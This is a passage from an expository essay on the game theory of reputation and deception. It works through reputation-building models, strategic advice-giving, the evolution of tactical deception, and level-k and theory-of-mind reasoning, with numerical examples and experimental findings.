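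The incumbent must be patient to bluff. If it values a payoff in the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the same payoff today, it gives in to the first entrant. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that even if every entrant knows the incumbent is weak, it may fight to keep its reputation with the others, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know it. Milgrom and John Roberts developed such arguments in a companion paper in the same issue, using models with more institutional detail.

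Bluffing is much less profitable when both sides can do it. Kreps and Wilson also studied one entrant who faces the same incumbent repeatedly and may also be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. A weak entrant keeps entering to look tough, and a weak incumbent keeps fighting for the same reason. In each round, both are very likely to hold out, and both lose money until one of them gives in.

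Cleverness helps only up to a point in these bluffs. A weak incumbent has to know what a tough one would do and copy it, and it can't earn more than *a* from any entrant.

### What a reputation is worth

Kreps and Wilson solved a particular game with a known last round. In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a minimum for what a patient player can earn from a reputation in many games without a last round. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain it with a firm that serves a new customer in each period. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff:

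| | Customized product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The customer prefers the customized product if she thinks high effort is more than 50% likely. In a single round, the firm always does better with low effort, so she buys the standard product and the firm earns 1.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a type that always works hard. This probability is the firm's reputation. An ordinary firm can imitate that type by working hard every time. A customer who still buys the standard product must think that the chance of high effort is at most ½, so when the firm does work hard, Bayes' rule at least doubles its reputation. After six such customers the reputation is at least 0.64, so no later customer buys the standard product. At worst, the firm earns nothing from those six and 2 from each of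 the others. If it values each period 1% less than the one before, its discounted average payoff is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88.

Since the firm can always choose to do this, it earns at least that much in every equilibrium. This holds whatever other types the customers consider possible, as long as they give this one a 1% probability.

When customers can't see effort directly, surprises are harder to count. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, solved this by measuring how wrong a prediction is. If results *x* occur with probabilities *P*(*x*) and the customer expects them with probabilities *Q*(*x*), her prediction error is the relative entropy

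Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

This error is zero if her prediction is right and positive otherwise. Let μ be the prior probability of the hard-working type. If the firm always works hard, its customers' expected errors, summed over all periods, cannot exceed −ln μ.

The proof is short. Customers give probability μ to the firm being the hard-working type, so they must give any sequence of results at least μ times the probability that this type would produce it. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/μ for the whole sequence. The chain rule for relative entropy then splits the total error into the errors for each period.

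With μ = 0.01, the total is at most 4.6. If customers can see effort, each one who buys the standard product makes an error of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so there can be at most six of them, as before. If they see only the result, which is good two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort, a customer who thinks both effort levels equally likely makes an error of only 0.057. The firm may then have to serve about 81 such customers on average, so it needs to be much more patient. If it values each period only 0.1% less than the one before, it still earns at least 1.84.

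Such a small doubt is enough because the total error depends on the logarithm of the prior. Reducing the prior from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the error, from 4.6 to 13.8.

The reward for a reputation can be compared with what the firm could earn by publicly binding itself to a policy. The most it could earn that way is almost 2.5, by committing to high effort slightly more than half the time. Mailath and Samuelson show that a patient firm can get close to this through reputation alone, if customers give some probability to types that mix high and low effort in this way. But the 2.5 comes from the payoffs in the table, and better reasoning by the firm doesn't change it.

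A firm can also fail to build a reputation. If customers can refuse to buy, and nobody then learns how hard the firm would have worked, suspicious customers never see evidence that would change their minds. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of such a game in which the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it may be the hard-working type. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because it wants competitors to stay out of its markets.

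### Why reputations fade

In 2004, Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed that when others see a player's actions only imperfectly, a false reputation eventually disappears. For example, customers who see only the good and bad results of an ordinary firm end up almost certain that it is ordinary.

To see why, suppose customers stayed unsure forever. They could do so only if they expected an ordinary firm to work as hard as the hard-working type, because otherwise the growing record of results would reveal the firm's type. Customers who expect hard work from both types buy the customized product even after a run of bad results. An ordinary firm eventually realizes this and makes less effort, since it can then earn 3 instead of 2 and no customer will react for a long time. Customers were therefore wrong to expect hard work from an ordinary firm, which contradicts the assumption.

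If customers see every action, the firm can keep its reputation forever, because a single lapse would destroy it. If they see only noisy results, a lapse looks like bad luck, so the firm is tempted to lapse now and then and eventually loses its reputation.

The firm can still profit from a reputation that won't last. Fudenberg and Levine's minimum applies to the firm's payoff measured from the start, and most of that payoff comes from periods before the reputation is lost. Mailath and Samuelson report that with the noisy results above, a sufficiently patient firm can expect more than 1.75 per period, compared with 1 without the initial doubt, even though it is almost certain to end up making low effort forever.

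Information from outside has a similar effect. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a model in which customers see effort perfectly and also get a clue to the firm's type in every period, regardless of what the firm does. If each clue is right 60% of the time, a very patient firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77. If clues are right more than about 78% of the time, that guaranteed payoff falls to zero.

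A reputation lasts only if something renews other players' doubt about the player's type. Mailath and Samuelson survey models in which this happens because the type can change or because newcomers see only part of the record. In a fixed population with a complete but noisy record, a deceiver's gains are temporary, which gives little reason to expect unlimited growth.

### Telling the truth until a lie pays

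In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an agent who has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and sometimes then benefits from exploiting that trust.

Suppose an adviser knows which of two equally likely options is right, and a receiver must choose between them. She wins the stakes if she chooses correctly, loses them if she doesn't, and afterwards finds out which was right. She thinks the adviser is a friend with probability 0.6. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she wins. She follows the advice until she catches the adviser lying and ignores it from then on, so an enemy can deceive her only once. Until then, he loses the stakes each time he tells the truth.

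| Stakes in three rounds | Enemy lies in round 1 | Enemy lies in round 2 | Enemy lies in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the last round is worth 10, the enemy tells the truth twice and then lies, for a total of −1 − 3 + 10 = 6. If it is worth 4, he does better to lie in the second round. With only two rounds, he waits to lie if the second stake is more than twice the first.

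The receiver has good reason to listen. In the first case she expects to win 1 and 3, then either win 10 with probability 0.6 or lose 10 with probability 0.4, so she gains 6 on average. If she thought the sender was more likely to be an enemy than a friend, an enemy would sometimes have to tell the truth even in the last round, because otherwise she would do the opposite of what he said, as in hide and seek.

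Some evidence suggests that people build trust to exploit it. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, malevolent senders saved their first lie for the key period roughly a quarter of the time. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes a computational model tested on data from an online experiment. In the model, a lie's success depends mainly on whether the receiver trusts the sender, who can build that trust with consistently true signals and exploit it later.

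Liars stay credible longer if honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to people whose inside information about an asset is unreliable. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and listeners think that a dishonest one always says the opposite of what he has learned. If they start out 60% sure that the adviser is honest, a wrong tip lowers that to 27%, whereas in Sobel's model it would fall to zero. One correct tip then brings it back to 60%. Benabou and Laroque found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. But Mailath and Samuelson note that in the equilibria Benabou and Laroque study, listeners do learn the manipulator's type in the long run.

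A reputation for knowing nothing can be useful. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have a source of secret information about a target. The target knows that the spy is an adversary but not whether the source exists. The spy appears ignorant by leaving the information unused for a while, and the target then acts more openly. The spy tells no lie and may not send any message.

A double agent has to maintain two reputations at once. In *Le Bureau des Légendes*, the agent survives only while both intelligence services believe the relationship is worth continuing. The arrangement always collapses, because both services keep updating their beliefs, the risk of exposure accumulates, and the approaching end of the relationship gives each side a reason to stop cooperating.

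A possible victim can respond by controlling the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an informed sender who doesn't know whether the receiver shares his interests. A biased receiver wants accurate information to use for her own purposes, but once she openly uses it that way, she gets no more of it. The players can divide the total stakes between periods as they like. If the possible bias is large and the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough, they start small and raise the stakes over time.

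Leaving most of the stakes for later gives a biased receiver a reason to behave well now. Atakan and colleagues find that the stakes grow just fast enough to make her indifferent between imitating an unbiased receiver and exploiting the sender, and she does each some of the time. The greater the possible bias, the smaller the stakes at first and the faster they grow. The sender doesn't want to expose a biased receiver at the start, because he would rather communicate with her than not communicate at all.

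### Gossip and the return on cheating

In most of these models, a reputation depends on a public record, but in larger groups people often have to rely on what others tell them. Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for helping someone because that person has helped others. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modeled it with image scores. A player's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing, and players help only those whose score is high enough.

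A simplified version shows how much this depends on accurate information. Let *b* now stand for what a person gains by receiving help and *c* for what a person loses by giving it. Suppose everyone helps unless they have heard that the other person is a cheat, and each person has heard about any given other person with probability *r*. If all reports are true, a helper gains *b* − *c* on average. A lone cheat gets help only from those who haven't heard about him, so he gains *b*(1 − *r*) on average. Cheating is therefore worse than helping if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.6, helpers gain 2 and a cheat gains 1.2.

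False gossip reduces this advantage because it makes some cheats look like helpers and some helpers look like cheats. Suppose the same share *e* of reports is false for both groups. A slandered helper receives no help, but helpers also save the cost of helping others who have been slandered, so a helper earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − *re*). A cheat earns *b*(1 − *r*(1 − *e*)). With 20% of reports false, helpers still do better, earning 1.76 to the cheats' 1.56. With 30% false, cheats do better, earning 1.74 to the helpers' 1.64. The two earn the same when slightly more than a quarter of reports are false.

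The damage spreads further under image scoring, because someone who refuses to help a slandered person loses a point. Others may then refuse to help the person who refused, even though he was acting on what he had heard.

Gossip may be false by accident, but cheats also have a reason to make it false. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, point out that almost all models of conditional cooperation had assumed that cheats do nothing to hide their cheating. Their own model has three strategies:

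- Conditional cooperators try to help only those who cooperate. They help known defectors by mistake in a share *s* of interactions.
- Honest defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost *d* to conceal this, for example by cheating when nobody is watching or by lying about their past. Cooperators fail to recognize them with probability *q*.

A deceiver therefore gets help from a cooperator in a share *q* + *s* − *qs* of interactions. A few deceivers can spread among cooperators if

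*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

With McNally and Jackson's values of *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, cooperators earn 1 among themselves. If *q* is 0.8, deceivers earn 1.26 − *d*, so they spread if *d*, the cost of deception, is less than 0.26. If *q* is 0.5, they earn 0.9 − *d* and can't spread even if *d* is zero.

An honest defector among cooperators would earn only 0.3, because they would recognize him. In a group where nobody checked, he would do as well as a deceiver without losing anything to concealment, so tactical deception is worthwhile only because cooperators discriminate.

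But the deceivers' success doesn't last. Once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and each still loses *d*. Honest defectors don't have this loss, so they take over, and cooperation and deception both disappear.

For deception to persist, it must work less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators might learn to spot deceivers when they meet them often. The simplest version sets *q* equal to the share of the population who are not deceivers. Solving their equations with the same values shows what happens as deception becomes cheaper:

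| Cost of deception | Cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 36% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 0.04 | none | none | 0 |

Cooperators and deceivers earn the same in each mixed population, so deceivers also end up worse off when deception takes less effort. In the last row, deception takes so little effort that cooperators can't survive, and only honest defectors remain. Each deceiver gains by lying with less effort than the others, but if lying takes less effort for all of them, they eventually destroy the cooperation they depend on.

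This supports one part of the growth argument, because cooperation that depends on recognizing cheats rewards deception. It doesn't show that the skill involved keeps growing. The model has one kind of deceiver and one kind of cooperator, and the modelers fix in advance how detection improves. McNally and Jackson call for models of a cognitive arms race between the two sides.

They also tested whether primate species that cooperate in more ways deceive more often, as they should if each form of cooperation offers new opportunities for deception. They took reports of deception from Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue and later papers. They scored cooperation in each of 24 species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. The analysis accounted for evolutionary relationships between species, how much researchers had studied each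 one, and neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

More cooperative species had more reports of deception. In free-ranging animals, each additional point of cooperation raised the logarithm of the deception measure by 0.96 (standard error 0.34, *p* = 0.010). With captive animals included, the figure was 0.72 (standard error 0.23, *p* = 0.005). Neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either analysis.

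McNally and Jackson call this initial support rather than an authoritative test. Almost all the reports are anecdotes, and the score records only whether a behavior occurs, not how often. The correlation also can't show that cooperation came first. The result doesn't rule out a role for brain size either. The estimate for neocortex ratio in free-ranging animals was 0.83, almost as large as the one for cooperation, but its standard error was 0.63.

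## Reasoning about what the other player expects

In most of the models so far, players know one another's strategies even when they don't know one another's types. So no player can be better than another at working out what an opponent expects, which is the skill the growth argument is about. Models of recursive reasoning allow players to differ in this skill by letting them be wrong about how others think.

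### One level above the opponent

Level-k models start with a level-0 player who follows a simple rule, such as always choosing heads. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. The modeler supplies the payoffs and the level-0 rule, and the model returns a choice for each level. Finding a level-*k* player's choice takes only *k* best-reply calculations, so the work grows slowly with depth.

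In matching pennies, the matcher wins if the coins are the same and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose a level-0 player plays heads in both roles.

| Level | Matcher expects | Matcher plays | Mismatcher expects | Mismatcher plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | heads | – | heads |
| 1 | heads | heads | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails | heads | tails |
| 3 | tails | tails | tails | heads |
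| 4 | heads | heads | tails | heads |

Level 4 plays exactly as level 0 does, which gives the same four-step cycle as in hide and seek.

Every game with a finite number of actions has such a cycle. The two players' actions at one level determine their actions at the next, as long as they break ties by a fixed rule. Once a pair of actions repeats, the sequence that followed it must repeat too. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, this happens after at most *m* × *n* levels. In a small game, endless recursion therefore just repeats old behavior in a fixed order and creates no new skill.

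The table also applies to lying. Suppose a sender announces which of two places he will attack, and a receiver decides which to defend. The receiver is the matcher. For the sender, "heads" means telling the truth and "tails" means lying. For the receiver, "heads" means believing the announcement and "tails" means assuming the opposite. Senders at levels 1 and 2 lie, and receivers at levels 2 and 3 assume the opposite of what they hear, so a level-3 sender tells the truth, expecting the receiver to disbelieve it. Kongming, who lit real campfires for a general who took them for a trick, acted like a level-3 sender facing a level-2 receiver. A level-4 receiver would have taken the fires at face value, as would a receiver who never considered that they might be a trick.

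Recursion can lead to new behavior when a game has many actions in a natural order. In a well-known guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, a level-1 player in a large group guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. The guesses never repeat, but they approach the equilibrium of zero. A level-10 player guesses 0.9, so further reasoning barely changes the guess.

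### A mixture of shallower players

A level-10 player in these models believes that everyone else is at level 9, which is implausible for someone who reasons so carefully. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) instead assumes that a level-*k* player sees the others as a mixture of all the levels below *k*, in their true relative proportions. The player still overlooks anyone at level *k* or above. Camerer and colleagues justify this omission by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their own relative skill.

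They let the levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level *k* is

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

where τ is the average level. The share at each level is τ/*k* times the share at the level before, so levels far above the average are rare. With an average of 1.5, e^(−1.5) is 0.223, which is the share at level 0. Multiplying by 1.5, then by 0.75 and then by 0.5 gives the next three shares. The table also shows what each level would choose in the guessing game.

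| Level | Share of players | Guess in a level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The remaining 6.6% are at level 4 or above. A level-2 player in the hierarchy considers only levels 0 and 1, so she thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that.

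If the hierarchy describes the group correctly, the average guess is about 33.5 and the best guess is about 22.3. Deeper players in the hierarchy guess closer to 22.3 because their beliefs about the group leave out fewer people. A player who thinks everyone else is exactly one level below guesses too low at level 3 and does worse with each further step. Camerer and colleagues point out that, in their model, players at levels *k* and *k* + 1 end up with the same beliefs, choices and payoffs as *k* grows, so thinking harder eventually gains nothing.

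The hierarchy can also stop the cycle in matching pennies. If the average level is still 1.5 and level 0 still plays heads, mismatchers at level 1 and above all play tails, because they expect most matchers to play heads. Matchers play heads at levels 0 and 1 and tails from level 2 upwards. The endless cycle in the earlier table therefore depends on each player believing that the opponent is exactly one level below.

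This still takes little computation. The modeler works up from level 0, finds one best reply per level in each role, and averages over the levels already solved. This gives a forecast of how often a whole group will choose each action.

### Agents that learn during play

Level-k models and the cognitive hierarchy mostly describe a single encounter. When players meet repeatedly, they can also learn from one another's moves. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) built agents called *k*-ToM that learn this way.

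A 0-ToM agent treats the opponent as a coin whose bias may drift. It keeps an estimate *m* of the log-odds of heads, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and a variance *v* that measures its uncertainty. Write *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) for the probability of heads that *m* implies, and *w* for the volatility, which is how much drift the agent expects from round to round. Let *a* be 1 if the opponent plays heads and 0 if the opponent plays tails. After each move, the agent computes

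new *v* = 1 / [1/(*v* + *w*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

new *m* = *m* + (new *v*) × (*a* − *q*)

The term *a* − *q* is the prediction error. An uncertain agent has a larger *v*, so it learns more from each surprise. To predict the next move, the agent divides *m* by √(1 + 3*v*/π²) to allow for its uncertainty, then converts the result back into a probability. It then chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, with occasional errors.

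Suppose *m* starts at 0, *v* starts at 1, and *w* is 0. Seeing one heads raises the predicted probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.59, and a second raises it to 0.65. Despite its name, a 0-ToM agent chooses its move in response to a prediction, unlike a level-0 player who always plays heads.

A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM agent. It runs the 0-ToM calculation on its own past moves to estimate what the opponent now expects it to do. It doesn't know the opponent's volatility or error rate, so it infers both from the opponent's choices.

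From 2-ToM upwards, agents also have to learn the opponent's level. A *k*-ToM agent keeps a model of the opponent for every level from 0 to *k* − 1 and assigns each model a probability *W*. If model *j* gave the opponent's actual move a probability of *P*ⱼ, Bayes' rule gives

new *W*ⱼ = *W*ⱼ*P*ⱼ / Σ *W*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

For example, suppose a 2-ToM agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be 0-ToM or 1-ToM. Its model of a 0-ToM opponent predicts heads with probability 0.8, and its model of a 1-ToM opponent predicts heads with probability 0.3. If the opponent plays heads, the probability that it is 0-ToM rises from 0.5 to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. The agent also uses the prediction error to adjust its estimates of the opponent's volatility and errors at each possible level, with larger changes to the more probable models. Its forecast of the next move is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted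 by *W*.

A *k*-ToM agent uses the payoffs and the record of both players' moves to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own. The computation grows quickly with depth because each model of the opponent contains that opponent's own models of the agent. If the agent keeps all these models separate, it needs one learner at 0-ToM, two at 1-ToM, four at 2-ToM and sixteen at 4-ToM.

When Devaine and colleagues simulated hide and seek, 1-ToM agents predicted 0-ToM opponents very well. The 0-ToM agents did worse than guessing and were almost always wrong about their 1-ToM opponents, because they expected old habits to continue while their opponents avoided doing what they expected. Two agents of the same level can never identify each other's level, because each assumes that the other's is lower. From 2-ToM upwards, agents paired with an equal almost always concluded that the other was exactly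 one level below them.

Each move in a two-action game carries at most one bit of information about the opponent, which is one reason Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, went no deeper than level 1. Instead, they changed the payoffs from round to round. Their level-1 agents estimated how much an opponent cared about the other player's payoff, and this estimate remained useful when the game changed. When the payoffs could vary freely, self-interested level-1 agents came to dominate the simulated population, while tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, did no better than choosing at random. So modeling other minds can produce useful new behavior when the games keep changing, although Qi and Vul didn't test whether a second level adds anything.

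### Choosing an action for what others will infer

A *k*-ToM agent predicts the opponent's next move and replies to it. It doesn't consider how its reply will change what the opponent expects later. Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, include this effect in the agent's planning.

An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't fully see the state of its environment. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them as it observes more, and chooses actions for their present and future payoffs. In the interactive version, as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, the state includes the other agent:

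interactive state = (environment, other agent's goals and abilities, other agent's beliefs)

The other agent's beliefs may include a model of the first agent, one level shallower, with beliefs of its own. The nesting ends with an agent that reacts to events without modeling anyone.

After each move, the agent works out which goals and beliefs would have made the other player's action likely, and how its own action has changed the other player's beliefs. The output is a policy, a rule for choosing actions given current beliefs. An agent with such a policy may choose an action that looks bad in itself to influence what an agent that reasons less deeply will conclude.

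Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, showed this with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

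We can work out a simplified version by hand, assuming buyers never make mistakes. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5, and each step reduces her payoff by 1.

A naive buyer ignores the seller. She walks to the orange and gains 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, because the apple would give her 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The seller reasons that only someone who values the orange at 9 or more would walk that far, so he charges 9 for it. She buys it and gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

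A deeper buyer works out these prices before she moves. If she takes the apple, the seller will conclude that she values it at 1 or more. If every value from 1 to 10 then seems equally likely to him, he earns most on average by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. She deceives him by eating an apple she hardly likes, which loses her 0.5, and then gains 4.75 by buying the orange, for a total of 4.25.

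In this example, every deeper buyer takes the apple, whatever she prefers, so the naive seller's beliefs are wrong on average. This makes the deception systematic. A seller who models the deeper buyer knows he can learn nothing from her choice. If he initially thought all values from 0 to 10 were equally likely, he charges 5 for each fruit. He is no longer deceived, but the buyer who likes oranges still pays 5 instead of 9 because she has kept her preference hidden.

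The simulations by Alon and colleagues follow the same course, with buyers and sellers that make occasional errors. The buyers are programmed only to maximize their own payoffs, not to deceive. Deception results when they pursue this aim using a model of a seller whose interests conflict with theirs.

Alon and colleagues also simulated a buyer who models the skeptical seller, but she managed only small deceptions in a few settings. They suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in tasks like this one. The simplified example shows one reason. Seeing a naive buyer's choice reduces the seller's uncertainty about her tastes by 0.47 bits on average, whereas seeing a deeper buyer's choice does not reduce it at all. Reasoning further therefore cannot hide any more information about her tastes.

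The computation grows rapidly with planning depth. If there are *M* possible models of an agent, planning at depth *k* requires solving *M*^*k* separate planning problems. With ten models, that is 1,000 problems at depth 3 and 100,000 at depth 5. Alon and colleagues conclude that agents can't feasibly compute the best policy exactly at higher levels.

Expecting the other player to reason more deeply than they do can be harmful. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and so lost payoffs. A little depth of reasoning can also expose someone to lies that would otherwise have no effect. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes a speaker who lies about what she believes. A listener who can't reason about other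 people's beliefs learns nothing from her statement, so it can't mislead him about what she believes.

### How deeply people reason

People rarely seem to go beyond a few steps of reasoning. Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps separately for 60 sets of choices from various games. The median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. In the guessing game, the average was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for American high-school students, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. Higher stakes also seemed to matter, as the estimate roughly doubled in one version of the guessing game when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per person in each round. In unpublished data on signaling games, where players must work out what a message reveals about its sender, the average was below 1.

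These levels describe players' choices and may not measure their ability to reason. A game theorist who expects everyone else to be at level 1 should choose like a level-2 player, however deeply she can reason. Devaine and colleagues similarly say that an agent's level in their model could represent its belief about how deeply others reason instead of a limit on its own reasoning.

A betting game shows where people's reasoning about the other player fails. One of four equally likely states, A to D, occurs, and a bet takes place only if both players agree to it.

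| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player I wins** | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| **Player II wins** | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |

Player I learns only whether the state is in the pair A–B or the pair C–D. Player II can identify A and D but can't tell B from C. Player II should obviously refuse to bet in A. Player I should therefore refuse after learning "A or B", because a bet will take place only in B, where she loses 28. Player II should then refuse after learning "B or C", because a bet will take place only in C, where Player II loses 20. Player I should then refuse after learning "C or D", so no bet should ever take place.

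In an experiment by Ylva Søvik that Camerer and colleagues discuss, no Player II bet when the state was A, but 77% of Player Is bet after learning "A or B", and 83% of Player IIs bet after learning "B or C". A cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 thinking steps predicts a lot of betting, but it doesn't correctly predict how betting varies with what players learn. It predicts that 46% bet after learning "A or B", when 77% did, and that 89% bet after learning "C or D", when 53% did.

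Top, de Weerd and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, gave people an easy way to cooperate and an easy way to lie. In their Mod-Signal game, two players simultaneously pick a number from 1 to 24, with the numbers arranged in a circle. A player scores a point by picking the number one step clockwise of the other player's, and the other player loses nothing. Before each round, one player signals which number she will pick, but she can then pick a different one. The players take turns signaling.

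The two players could score a point in every round if the signaler picked the number she had announced and the receiver picked the next one. But when the 21 students in the experiment played each other, signalers kept their word in only 26% of rounds, and receivers picked the next number in only 30%. In these games, one of the two students always stopped cooperating within the first three rounds. Across all games, including those against a computer agent that they couldn't distinguish from a person, the students earned about 15% of the points that full cooperation would have brought.

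The choices also show how far players reasoned. A receiver who believes the signal *s* picks *s* + 1. A signaler who foresees this picks *s* + 2, and a receiver who foresees that picks *s* + 3. Signalers' choices had peaks at *s*, *s* + 2 and *s* + 4, and receivers' choices had peaks at *s* + 1, *s* + 3 and *s* + 5, with each peak smaller than the one before. Top and colleagues interpret these peaks as zero-, first- and second-order theory of mind, and few players seemed to go further. Players also tended to take longer to choose numbers further from the signal. Even this larger game has a cycle, since a signaler who reasoned to the twelfth order would return to the number she announced.

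In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) had used agents with theory of mind to explain why people's choices move around the circle in an earlier version of the game without signals. But in that version a player could start reasoning from either player's last move, so the player's order of theory of mind was harder to identify.

The low rate of cooperation is harder to interpret. Each student received 10 euros regardless of score, so cooperation earned points but no money, and 18 of the 21 described the game in competitive terms. A false signal wasn't always deception, since after a few broken promises both players may have stopped expecting the signal to be true. The computer agent had a bug that affected 59 of its 400 rounds, although its play didn't differ significantly from the students' on any of the measures tested.

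### The choice of level 0

Every prediction in these models depends on what level 0 does, which the modeler chooses. Camerer and colleagues let level 0 choose at random and call this assumption a placeholder. In matching pennies, the assumption can determine whether depth of reasoning affects behavior. If level 0 tosses a fair coin, a level-1 player has no reason to prefer either side. If she then tosses a coin too, so does everyone above her, and players at every level behave alike.

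Devaine and colleagues accept that the choice of level 0 is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that evolution leaves few plausible candidates. Selection would remove agents that ignored feedback or imitated their opponents without considering payoffs, because both would do badly in many kinds of interaction. If level 0 played the equilibrium strategy, every deeper agent would play it too, and deeper reasoning would bring no advantage. A simple reinforcement learner, which repeats whatever has brought rewards, remains plausible, but it behaves much like a 0-ToM agent, and in competitive games agents at 2-ToM and above tend to mistake one for the other. They therefore expect their results to hold under any reasonable choice of level 0.

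This is a good reason to start with some kind of learner in repeated games. But they added reinforcement learners only as competitors in their simulated populations, and did not rebuild the whole hierarchy on top of them. The argument also doesn't cover what people assume about a stranger in a single encounter, before anyone has learned anything. The Mod-Signal game makes this easier by giving both players an obvious place to start.

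The cycle in matching pennies doesn't depend on the starting point. All four combinations of heads and tails belong to the same cycle, so changing level 0's fixed rule changes what each level plays, but level 4 still repeats level 0.

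## Whether deeper reasoning pays

Most people in the experiments stopped after one or two steps of reasoning, although a player who goes one step further than everyone else can often earn more. To find out whether evolution would favor the extra step, modelers treat depth of reasoning as an inherited trait. Players who reason to different depths meet at random, and the depths whose players earn more become more common.

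### One step of selection

Modelers call the standard rule replicator dynamics. Let *x*ₖ be the share of the population at level *k*, πₖ the average payoff at that level, and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. In each step,

change in *x*ₖ = *x*ₖ(πₖ − π̄)

Levels that earn more than the average grow, and the shares still add up to 1.

For example, suppose animals meet in pairs over food, and each acts as a "hawk" or a "dove". A dove always gets 0. A hawk gains 1 from a dove but loses 2 in a fight with another hawk, so a hawk does better than a dove only if fewer than a third of opponents are hawks. The animals reason as in the cognitive hierarchy. Level 0 chooses at random, so level 1 expects half of its opponents to be hawks and acts as a dove. Level 2 expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1. With the shares below, it expects one opponent in six to be a hawk, so it acts as a hawk.

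| Level | Share | Acts as | Average payoff | Change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | hawk half the time | −0.25 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | dove | 0 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | hawk | −0.5 | 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1 | 30% |

The average payoff is −0.25. Half of the population are hawks, so level 2 does worst. Each level-2 player correctly sees that levels 0 and 1 leave room for more hawks, but overlooks the other level-2 players who see the same thing. Level 2 shrinks until a third of the population are hawks and everyone earns zero. If selection works in small steps, the population settles at about 19% level 0, 57% level 1 and 24% level 2.

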